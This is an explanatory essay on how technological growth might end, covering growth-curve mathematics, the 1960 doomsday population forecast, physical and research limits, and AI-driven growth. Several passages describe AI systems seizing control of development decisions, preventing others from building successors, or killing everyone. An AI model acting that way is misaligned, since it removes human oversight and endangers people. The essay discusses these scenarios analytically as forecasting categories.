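# How technological growth could end: satisfied wants, control by AI, or extinction

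## What it means for technological growth to flatten

Technological growth is the increase over time in what people can make and do with their knowledge and tools. It has no natural unit, so economists and forecasters track proxies such as output per person, the speed of a computer chip or, over very long periods, the number of people the planet supports. A growth curve is a plot of any such measure against time. World output and world population have both risen for centuries, but no such curve can rise forever, so a long-run forecast needs some view of how the rise ends.

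The level of a growth curve is its height at a given date, and the growth rate is the percentage by which the level rises in a year. The level can rise while the growth rate falls. A country whose output goes from 100 to 103 and then to 105 is richer each year, but its growth rate drops from 3% to 1.9%. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes this relative growth from absolute growth. Going from 1 unit to 2 is the same relative growth as going from 2 to 4, but the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3. "Growth rate" normally means the relative kind, and exponential growth is steady only in that sense.

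### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. With $A$ for the level, $A_0$ for the starting level and $k$ for the rate,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA, \qquad A(t) = A_0 e^{kt}.$$

A quantity that grows 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, whatever its starting level. As Thorstad points out, a thousandfold increase at that rate takes almost 350 years, compared with 20 years for a quantity that doubles every two years.

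Hyperbolic growth is faster because the percentage rate itself rises with the level. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of how AI might speed up its own development, uses the general form $dA/dt = kA^r$. Setting $r = 1$ gives back the exponential, $r = 0$ gives a straight line, and any $r$ above 1 gives a hyperbola. The simplest case is $r = 2$:

$$A(t) = \frac{A_0}{1 - kA_0t}.$$

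If the level again starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year, it reaches 2 after 25 years, 4 after 37.5 and 8 after 43.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity in year 50.

Real quantities do not become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone working on such models thinks they do. Something the model leaves out must take over before the infinite date. World population is the standard example. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in which continued hyperbolic growth led to an infinite population by 2026. At the start of that year, the population was a little over eight billion. Growth can also be faster than exponential without having an infinite date. Under Ord's equation $dA/dt = A\log A$, a level of 2 becomes about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and more than a million after three, but it stays finite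 at every date.

A logistic curve looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, $K$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right).$$

The bracket slows growth as the level approaches the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 and $k$ at 2%, growth is 1.98% a year when the level is 1, 1% when it is 50 and 0.2% when it is 90. Biologists used S-shaped curves like this one for bacteria and animal populations long before forecasters applied them to technology. In technology forecasting, the ceiling represents the upper limit to technological progress, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024).

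The table below follows all three curves from level 1, with growth of about 2% a year at the start.

| Years from start | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 7.4 | no value after year 50 | 6.9 |
| 230 | 99 | no value | 50 |
| 340 | 898 | no value | 90 |

For the first century, the exponential and logistic columns are nearly the same. The logistic equation always includes the term that eventually stops the growth, but at first that term is too small to notice. This is why, as Ord observes, growth that looks exponential so often turns out to be the start of an S-curve.

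### Slower growth, a constant level, a falling level

For a long-run forecast, flattening means that the rate of technological growth falls towards zero and does not recover. People who predict "the end of progress" may mean this, something weaker, or something much worse.

In the mildest version, the level of technology keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2009) predicted this in *The Unmasking of True Human Nature*, writing that once people are satisfied, progress will still occur, "but fitfully and at a decelerating rather than accelerating rate". The molecular biologist Gunther Stent expected the level to become constant. According to a review by the Caltech scientists Dickerson and Delbruck, his 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* forecasts that progress will soon reach an upper limit and stop, because security wears away the will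 to continue. In a third version, the level falls, and people lose something they already had. World population may show a mild case of this. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection in which it flattens at around 11 billion by 2100 and perhaps declines after that.

Slower growth is the most ambiguous of these, because a falling growth rate does not always imply a ceiling. Suppose a level of 100 gains 2 units every year. Its growth rate is 2% at the start, 1% after 50 years and 0.2% after 450. The rate approaches zero, but the level keeps rising without limit. If the rate instead starts at 2% and halves every 50 years, the level never gets beyond about 4.2 times where it began. Both cases fit a forecast that growth will slow towards zero, so the forecast also needs to specify how fast the rate will fall.

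A flat stretch in the data, even a very long one, is weak evidence of a lasting flattening unless there is also a reason why nothing could restart growth. Dickerson notes in his review that farm technology stabilised after the first farmers had domesticated their plants and animals, and that as late as 1700 most people lived in a way that an early Neolithic farmer would have recognised. Someone in 3000 BC who said that farming had reached its ceiling would have been roughly right for several thousand years, until growth resumed.

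A plateau in one technology does not show that technology in general has flattened. Passenger aircraft, as de Grey remarks, have made little dramatic progress since Concorde, while other technologies have advanced rapidly. In the inventor Ray Kurzweil's theory, as *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises it, each technology follows its own S-curve to a plateau, but a steeper curve succeeds it, so the series as a whole stays exponential. Kurzweil's long-standing critic Theodore Modis replies that the series may be only the middle of one larger S-curve.

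### Three ways the growth could end

Technology can keep growing under human direction only if people want more of it, control whether to pursue it, and survive with enough of their institutions intact to do the work. Each of the three endings results when one of these conditions fails.

If the motive fails, inventors can still invent but no longer want to. The usual cause in such forecasts is satiation, the state in which more of something adds nothing to a person's satisfaction. Stent and de Grey both predicted that growth would end because people were satisfied. Satiation doesn't destroy knowledge, so technology would probably grow more slowly or stay at a constant level, at least at first.

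Under autonomous control, humans lose control of the decision, and AI systems choose which technologies to develop and how fast. Unlike the other outcomes in the group, this one does not by itself change the pace of development. The AI systems might halt development, let it continue without direction, or drive it much faster than people would have. Technological growth would flatten in only some of these cases.

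The last condition fails if the people and institutions that make progress do not survive. This could happen through extinction, or through an unrecovered collapse, in which some people live on but never rebuild a technological civilisation. In either case the level of technology falls, perhaps within a few years, so a logistic curve, which rises smoothly towards a ceiling, does not describe it.

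These categories overlap in one possible case, where AI systems kill everyone and then keep building. Humanity would be extinct and AI systems would be in control, but technology might still be growing. Forecasters have to decide beforehand where to count that case, or they will count it twice or not at all.

### Where the grouping comes from

The grouping adapts a list that the philosopher David Chalmers drew up for a narrower purpose in *The Singularity* (2010). In that paper, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine designs a better one, and so on. Chalmers defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there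 is AI, there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He qualifies each step with the phrase "absent defeaters".

Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". Potential defeaters "include disasters, disinclination, and active prevention". He assumes that someone who is able to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. If an able person does not do it, either the motivation or the circumstances must be the reason. Chalmers therefore classes disinclination and active prevention as motivational defeaters, and disasters and shortages of resources such as energy as situational ones.

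Any of these defeaters could occur at any step of the chain. Most humans might stop wanting AI+ as it drew near, or governments might block it by legal, financial or military means, though Chalmers doubts they could do so indefinitely. AI+ systems might decline to build successors, perhaps because their designers made them that way or because they work out that successors would not be in their interests. They might also be able to stop anyone else from building them. As for disasters, a nuclear war could set technological capacity back enormously, and a global war or an accident with self-copying nanomachines could stop progress entirely. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, but he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters at all.

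Chalmers's categories only partly match the three endings. Disasters correspond closely to extinction. Disinclination is broader than satiation, since people could refuse to build AI+ out of fear while still wanting many other things. Active prevention counts as autonomous control only when AI systems do the preventing, because when a government bans a line of research, humans are still deciding. An AI system that held control and had no wish to continue would fall under disinclination in Chalmers's scheme, even though people would no longer control the decision.

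The larger difference is that Chalmers applies his defeaters to a chain of ever more capable AI systems, not to technology in general. A permanent ban on AI+ would defeat the singularity, but medicine, energy and transport might still improve for centuries. Applying his list to all technology therefore extends his argument, and his view that motivational defeaters are the most likely may not hold for technology as a whole.

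De Grey has mentioned several of the same possibilities separately. In a 2006 talk, transcribed as *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (De Grey, 2007), he said that accelerating advances taper off "when people can't be bothered anymore", that society might examine a technology closely and decide against it, and that carelessly built AI might kill everyone. None of these remarks is about AI systems setting the pace of development for people who are still alive. The 2009 essay predicts satisfaction and mentions extinction only to call it unlikely. That October he gave a talk called "The Singularity and the Methuselarity", using "Methuselarity", a word he coined, for the point at which medicine outpaces ageing. The account of the talk in The New Atlantis covers how quickly anti-ageing therapies must improve and doesn't list ways technological growth could end.

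Growth could also end in ways other than these three. Physical limits could stop it, and so could a shortage of ideas, if each new discovery takes more research than the last. Chalmers calls obstacles like these structural obstacles and separates them from the defeaters. In one of his examples, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, and the endless series compounds to a total gain of only about 21%. In the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, which predates today's AI systems, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody ever works out how to write the necessary software. In all of these cases, growth stops even though people are still alive, want to go on and control the decision. The probabilities a forecaster gives to the three endings therefore need not add up to one.

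## Choosing a curve and fitting it to the past

To extend a growth curve, a forecaster has to decide what to measure, how far back to start and which formula to fit. These choices come before any statistical analysis and can determine the forecast.

World population over the two thousand years up to 1958 fits a hyperbola that becomes infinite in late 2026. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits a steeper hyperbola to estimates of world output for the years 1 to 1973, and this curve becomes infinite on 23 July 2005. But Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though growth in world output has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years.

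Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, can point to even slower growth. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that across countries and periods it tends to rise by a similar amount each year, not a similar percentage. If that continues, its percentage growth rate will keep falling even if productivity has no ceiling.

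The period matters for the same reason. Growth in the leading economies since the late nineteenth century looks like a steady exponential, but the world record from 10,000 BCE shows acceleration. Recent figures are better measured, but the long record contains more of the upheavals that a forecast over centuries has to allow for.

As for the formula, it brings its own ending with it, and fitting only supplies the numbers.

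### The doomsday forecast of 1960

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), written by three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. They started from the logistic curve, which biologists had fitted to fruit fly populations in milk bottles. Crowding makes each fly less likely to survive and reproduce, so growth slows as numbers rise. But the three thought that because people communicate and form coalitions, a larger human population might be better at overcoming hazards and so grow faster.

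Let $N$ be the population and $a$ the yearly birth rate minus the death rate. Their assumption was that $a$ rises with $N$:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN, \qquad a = a_0N^{1/m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{C}{(t_0 - t)^m}.$$

The population becomes infinite at $t_0$, which they called doomsday. They found 24 published estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, threw out any that seemed to copy others, and fitted the three constants by least squares:

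$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}.$$

The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. Because the exponent is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left before doomsday. The .87 in the fitted date corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Naming a day was a joke, since the date had an error of 5.5 years either way.

The table compares the formula with the population milestones that Popular Science (2026) lists.

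| Year | Formula at start of year (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.83 | about 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula's predictions were too low. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes an October 2026 essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who says the formula consistently beat the standard demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The population fell behind the curve in about 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

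*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence earlier, in the late 1970s. Both dates make sense, because one can compare either population levels or growth rates. Between 1974 and 1987 the actual population rose by 25%, while the formula's value rose by 32%. The population was already growing more slowly than the curve, but it started well above the curve, which took years to catch up.

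The growth rate had peaked even earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that its all-time peak came in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared. Cohen said of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Anyone who judged the forecast by population size would have waited about thirty years for a sign that it was going wrong.

Von Foerster and colleagues justified their confidence by calculating that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also pointed out that they were extending their data by only 4%. That figure is correct in years, but in their formula the population doubles about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and then infinitely many times in the next 69 years. They admitted that the formula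 also fails when extended far enough backwards, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before astronomers' estimates of when the universe began.

### Fewer births by choice

The paper's most famous line is that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Neither happened. The paper called for governments to prevent the squeeze with a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and calculated that the birth rate would have to fall to about half its 1960 level. SciTechDaily reports that the rate is now slightly below half, without a worldwide peoplo-stat. China and India tried coercion, but the economic demographer Dean Spears thinks births would probably have fallen there anyway.

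In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains what the formula left out. Population growth had accelerated mainly because fewer people died, especially children. Once child mortality was low, it had little further to fall. Births couldn't keep growth accelerating, because there is a biological limit to how many children a woman can have, and in surveys people almost everywhere say they want about two.

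The 1960 formula couldn't represent any of this, because it combined births and deaths into the single rate $a$. Two thousand years of population totals showed that $a$ was rising, but not that most of the rise came from falling death rates, which cannot go below zero. Some demographers and mathematicians objected at the time, and *Science* printed letters that called the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", but the authors stood by it.

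Of the three endings, the fall in births most resembles satiation, since people who had as many children as they wanted stopped having more. It is only a partial precedent, because births also fell due to the cost of raising children in cities and women's access to education and contraception. Someone who wants only two children may also still want much more of other things. Separately, a smaller population may slow technological growth by producing fewer new ideas.

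Birchenall criticizes von Foerster for turning a temporary pattern into a universal law. He points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the Neolithic trend would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000. People who worry about depopulation today can make the same mistake in the other direction. As a parody, Birchenall applies Japan's natural decrease of 0.77% a year to the whole world and gives 5 May 3108 as the date the last person disappears. (A constant decline at that rate would still leave about two million people in 3108, so the date must involve some other assumption.) He gives the same warning about forecasts of technology and AI, where current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

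Ediev is more generous to the old model, suggesting that larger populations may have produced more knowledge, which helped more people survive. The hyperbola may have captured that feedback, even though the feedback couldn't last. When the predicted date arrived, researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* describes how many laughed at the old forecast that day and then discussed newer threats, including AI.

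### A refit with data to 2023

One response to a failed fit is to add the new data and fit again. Yakovenko (2025) did this in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, using population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. The paper plots $1/N$, the inverse of population, against time. If $N = C/(t_0 - t)$, the plot is a straight line that falls to zero at $t_0$, so it shows whether growth is hyperbolic and when it would become infinite.

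On that plot, Yakovenko finds a good straight line only from about 1700 to 2000, which would reach zero in 2030 if extended. Population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE and then somewhat faster than exponentially until 1700. Its speed of growth quadrupled around that date, which he links to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The 1960 paper's single hyperbola for all of history therefore combines periods in which population grew in different ways.

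After 2000 the points bend away from the line. To follow them, he adds a cutoff time of 32 years:

$$N = \frac{2.63 \times 10^{11}}{\sqrt{(2030 - t)^2 + 32^2}}.$$

Far from 2030, this curve is almost the same as the hyperbola. Close to 2030, the second term dominates, and the population peaks at about 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite. The United Nations expects the peak more than fifty years later, in the mid-2080s.

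This formula matches the last three centuries well, but there are good reasons to doubt its forecast. It is symmetrical about 2030, so its predicted fall to 5.8 billion by 2062 mirrors the rise since 1998. The peak hasn't happened yet, so no data from after it support the predicted fall. The population is also already around 8.3 billion according to Popular Science, although Yakovenko used a World Bank series that runs slightly lower than the United Nations one.

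The date at which the curve reaches infinity is hard to determine even when the data follow a hyperbola. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette fitted data up to 2000 with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and obtained exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, so a later date can be offset by a higher exponent. The 1960 paper gave an error of only 0.009 for its exponent, but later fits produced values from 0.7 to 1, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*. Such an error margin assumes that the formula is right and covers only the scatter of the points around the curve.

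### Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's random paths

World output is a more natural measure of technology than population is. Two influential models of the long history of world output differ on whether growth accelerates smoothly or in jumps.

The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two million years of world output with three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. Output grows at a steady rate within each mode, and growth speeds up only when a faster mode takes over. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson explains the smoother transition to industry by the fact that industry grew alongside farming, whereas farming replaced hunting.

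Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave the current doubling time as 15 years. At that rate, a few-hundredfold increase takes about eight doublings, or 120 years, and Hanson thought the industrial mode had already lasted about a century. If the next mode is a hundred times faster, output will double in about 55 days. His 1998 estimate was a doubling time of between one month and four years, with the transition in the next 50 years or so. In 2000 he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time measured in days might appear within the next century. He was right to be cautious, since three modes provide only two transitions from which to predict a third.

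David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) kept the hyperbola but added randomness. His model treats world output since 10,000 BCE as one of many paths history might have taken. Output tends to grow faster the larger it is, but random shocks push it up or down at every step, and their effects carry forward. Running the model into the future gives a range of paths instead of one curve. In the 2020 version, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047.

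Roodman didn't expect output to become infinite. The technical draft, Roodman (2020), took the good fit as a sign that the human system is unstable, more than that it is destined to rise. The newer version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), uses the model to challenge a conventional forecast. An economist looking at present conditions might reasonably expect growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries are catching up with the leaders. Roodman asks how likely that outcome would seem to someone who knew only the long record.

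If growth stays near 2.5% for the rest of the century, Hanson can explain it as a continuation of the industrial mode, whereas a hyperbolic model could explain it only as a longer and longer run of bad luck. Yakovenko's finding of a sharp change around 1700 also fits a sequence of modes more easily than a single law, though it is about population, not output.

Both models depend heavily on ancient figures that nobody measured. Hanson built on a series by the economist Brad De Long, who joined estimates of modern world output to estimates of much earlier populations. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so early output is roughly population multiplied by a nearly constant income. The older part of the output curve is therefore mostly the population curve again, and the two can't count as independent evidence for acceleration. A smooth curve can fit a few of these reconstructed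 points extremely well and still reveal little about what caused growth, or about slumps that may have occurred between them.

### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

Neither Hanson nor Roodman includes a ceiling. A forecaster could add one by fitting a logistic curve, but could not determine the ceiling's height from the fit while the level is still far below it.

Under the logistic equation, the growth rate today is $k(1 - A/K)$, where $A$ is today's level, $K$ is the ceiling and $k$ is the growth rate without a ceiling. If $k$ is 3%, growth now is 2.85% a year with a ceiling 20 times today's level, and 2.985% with a ceiling 200 times today's level. The two rates differ by only 0.135 percentage points, yet the first curve reaches its midpoint in about 98 years and the second in about 176, at a level ten times as high.

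It would take decades of data to tell the two ceilings apart. After 25 years, the level has risen 2.01-fold under the lower ceiling and 2.11-fold under the higher one. This 5% difference is smaller than the 7% by which the population estimates of 1960 typically differed from the curve fitted to them. The growth rates clearly separate only after 50 years, when they are about 2.4% and 2.9%. In practice, $k$ isn't known in advance either, so growth of 2.85% today could equally mean a $k$ of 2.85% and no ceiling.

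The way growth slows as the level rises could distinguish these cases. On a plot of growth rate against level, a logistic curve becomes a straight line that slopes down to zero at the ceiling. With a ceiling 20 times today's level, growth falls from 2.85% to 2.70% while the level doubles, and a line through those two points reaches zero at 20. But an error of just 0.1 percentage points in each rate can roughly halve the estimated ceiling or remove it entirely. If the measured rates are 2.95% and 2.60%, the line reaches zero at about 9. If they are 2.75% and 2.80%, growth seems to be speeding up and the line implies no ceiling.

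A more flexible formula makes the difficulty worse. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) describes 12,000 years of population with one equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to $e^{cN}$. When $cN$ is small, a negative $c$ gives approximately logistic growth, zero gives exponential growth and a positive $c$ gives hyperbolic growth. The equation can match every period if $c$ changes over time, and in the paper's fit $c$ switches from positive to negative around 1970.

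Zaccone and Trachenko's projections differ widely. With the positive value from before 1970, the population becomes infinite as early as 2053. With the negative value, it reaches about 74 billion in 2260. If a crisis made the planet's limits take effect today, the population would halve by 2064, but that case adds a ceiling of two billion people, which they take from outside estimates rather than from their curve. The equation does not predict when $c$ will change next.

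Epidemics offer a faster test, because total infections follow an S-shaped curve that runs its course in months. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (Castro et al., 2020) fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Covid-19 data from Spain. While cases were still rising, even if growth had visibly slowed, it was impossible to predict when the peak would come or whether the lockdown was strong enough to produce one. The forecasts were reliable for a short time and then diverged very quickly. The same happened with error-free artificial data, so better counting would not have solved the problem.

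An early estimate of a ceiling has to come from knowledge of whatever is growing. For population, people already knew in 1960 that death rates can fall only so far and that a woman can have only so many children. For technology, an estimate could draw on the laws of physics and the supply of new ideas.

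## Checking whether physics or a shortage of ideas would stop growth first

Physical limits or a shortage of ideas must eventually slow growth, so satisfied wants, control by AI, or extinction could stop it only by coming first. At today's growth rates, a shortage of ideas would slow growth long before physical limits did. AI could reverse that order by supplying far more researchers, and growth might then reach physical limits within a few lifetimes or less.

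A forecaster can also mistake a supply limit for satiation, because growth levels off whether people cannot get more or do not want more. The astrophysicist Robin Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that nobody has detected alien civilisations because technology everywhere levels off without another leap as large as electricity. One reason he gives is that the laws of nature limit what anyone can build. But he also notes that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, and infers that a civilisation with a stable population may have no strong reason to use much more. More efficient engines and heavy industry moving abroad could also explain that fall, even if Americans still wanted more of what energy provides.

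### Atoms, energy and waste heat

Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), calculates how long ordinary growth could last. If output grows 2% a year for 8,200 years, it multiplies by

$$1.02^{8200} \approx 3 \times 10^{70}.$$

On a high estimate, the Milky Way contains about $5 \times 10^{69}$ atoms, and nobody could reach matter beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

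The date hardly depends on how much economic activity an atom can support. Even if each atom could support a million of today's economies, that would delay the date by only about 700 years. The growth rate matters much more. An economy that doubled every year would reach these limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach them within 20.

Energy would run out sooner than atoms. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows 2.3% a year, or about tenfold per century. At that rate, energy use would match the Sun's output after 1,400 years and that of all the stars in the galaxy combined after 2,500.

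On Earth, heat becomes a problem earlier still, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, even if generating it releases no carbon. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add this heat to the planet's energy balance:

$$\frac{\Delta T}{T_0} = \left(1 + \frac{4Q}{(1-\alpha)S}\right)^{1/4} - 1.$$

Here $T_0$ is the surface temperature without the extra heat (288 K), $Q$ is the heat from technology per square metre, $S$ is the incoming sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and $\alpha$ is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects (0.3). Today $Q$ is about 0.04 watts per square metre, far less than the 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases people have added.

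Balbi and Lingam consider two warming thresholds. About 6 K might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and at about 42 K the planet could start losing its water. By their equation, energy use would have to reach roughly 500 times today's level for the lower threshold and 4,300 times for the higher one. That would take about 315 and 420 years at 2% annual growth, or about 630 and 840 years at 1%. Their headline figure of at most about 1,000 years at 1% growth counts from the start of industrial growth around 1800, so more than two centuries of it have already passed.

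Even perfect solar panels would postpone each threshold by only about 60 years at 2% growth. They would absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected, adding heat equal to 30% of the energy they supplied. Wind and hydroelectric power may add no heat directly, but it is unclear whether they could supply enough energy.

These limits apply only to energy use at the Earth's surface, so technology could keep improving within them. Balbi and Lingam point out that people could also shade the planet or move energy-intensive work into space. Or people could let energy use level off and keep finding better uses for it. Since 1979, American output per person has risen a great deal while energy use per person has fallen.

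### Whether value can grow without more matter

Economic output measures value, and a better song or medicine may need no more atoms than a worse one. A commenter on *This Can't Go On* at the Effective Altruism Forum found the connection between GDP and atoms "a bit obscure". If people can always find more valuable ways to arrange the same matter, the number of atoms doesn't limit economic output.

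Karnofsky tests this reply in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Suppose, very implausibly, that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Suppose also that there is one person for every atom in the galaxy, and that each lives a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the world economy would reach this total value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 after overcounting the seconds in a year by a factor of ten.) For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those perfect years would have to become about 20 billion times better.

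Even this extremely generous allowance for value extends growth by less than a thousand years. Karnofsky concedes that this is not a proof, because no known law limits how much people could value an experience. The reply works better over shorter periods. If people keep getting more value from each unit of energy, output could keep growing long after waste heat forces energy use to level off. So at 2% growth, physics gives forecasters little reason to expect a slowdown in this century or the next.

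### Research productivity and the number of researchers

Ideas could run short much sooner. Economists often describe their supply with an equation that Charles Jones, now at Stanford, introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cL^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}, \qquad \text{so the growth rate is } \frac{cL^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

$A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $c$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If $\lambda$ is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If $\beta$ is 1, they add the same amount every year, and if it is above 1, they add less each year.

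Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, adjusted for cost. In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, it fell by about 5% a year, which halves it every 13 years.

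Satiation does not explain the chip figures. Companies paid for 18 times as much research to keep chips improving at the same pace, and they would probably have cut that spending if customers had stopped wanting better chips.

Technology grows at a steady rate only if $\lambda$ times the growth rate of the number of researchers equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of technology. The next table uses $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, values that Jones has since taken from the 2020 study. In each row, technology starts at level 1 and initially grows at 1% a year.

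| Number of researchers | Level after 100 years | Level after 500 years | Growth rate after 500 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 1.8 | 7.6 | 0.33% | none |
| Stays constant | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.06% | none |
| Shrinks 0.5% a year | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.01% | 1.9 |

Growth slows even in the top row, because keeping it at 1% would require the number of researchers to grow 3% a year. Rich countries sustained increases of that size for decades, partly by moving a larger share of their workers into research. Countries such as India can still do this, but the share can't rise above 100%, and once it stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population.

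A shrinking population would put a ceiling on technology rather than only slow its growth, and living standards would level off, as Charles Jones showed in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). If the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year for ever, all future research adds up to only 200 years of work by today's researchers. In the table, that would raise technology 1.9-fold. Even if ideas never got harder to find ($\beta = 0$), the ceiling would be only 7.4 times the starting level.

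This plateau would be especially easy to mistake for satiation because it would result from people choosing to have few children. They might still want medicines that nobody was left to invent.

*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) also ties long-run growth to population growth, while saving and research spending mainly affect the level of output. In its model, growth can come in cycles. Knowledge accumulates until new ideas become so hard to produce that innovation drops sharply, then the stock of knowledge shrinks and innovation gets easier again. A forecaster who saw only the drop might mistake it for a lasting flattening.

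### How AI could remove the shortage of researchers

For most of history, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. In a 2021 report on explosive growth, meaning growth of world output above 30% a year, Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop. Higher output would pay for more AI systems to do research, and their ideas would raise output again, without the wait for children to grow up.

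A simple model shows how strong this loop could be. Suppose machines do all the work, in factories and in research. If there are $K$ machines, output is $AK$, and a share $s$ of it goes into building more machines, then the number of machines grows at the rate $sA$. Better technology therefore makes the research workforce itself grow faster. As growth speeds up, the growth rate of technology settles at about $\lambda/(1+\beta)$ times that of the machines, so

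$$\frac{dA}{dt} \approx \frac{\lambda s}{1+\beta}A^2.$$

This is hyperbolic growth. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 halves its speed but doesn't prevent it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives the general reason. Standard growth models already have increasing returns, because doubling all inputs, including ideas, more than doubles output. The inability to buy more people with output has held growth back in these models, but output could buy more AI.

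Automated factories matter at least as much to this result as automated research. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, since machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it without automated production.

AI companies may automate their own research well before anyone automates factories. With a fixed supply of chips, better software would still let them run more AI researchers. If their number is proportional to $A$, the growth rate becomes $cA^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Economists call the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ the returns to research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for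 three areas of AI research, all above the threshold of 1. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

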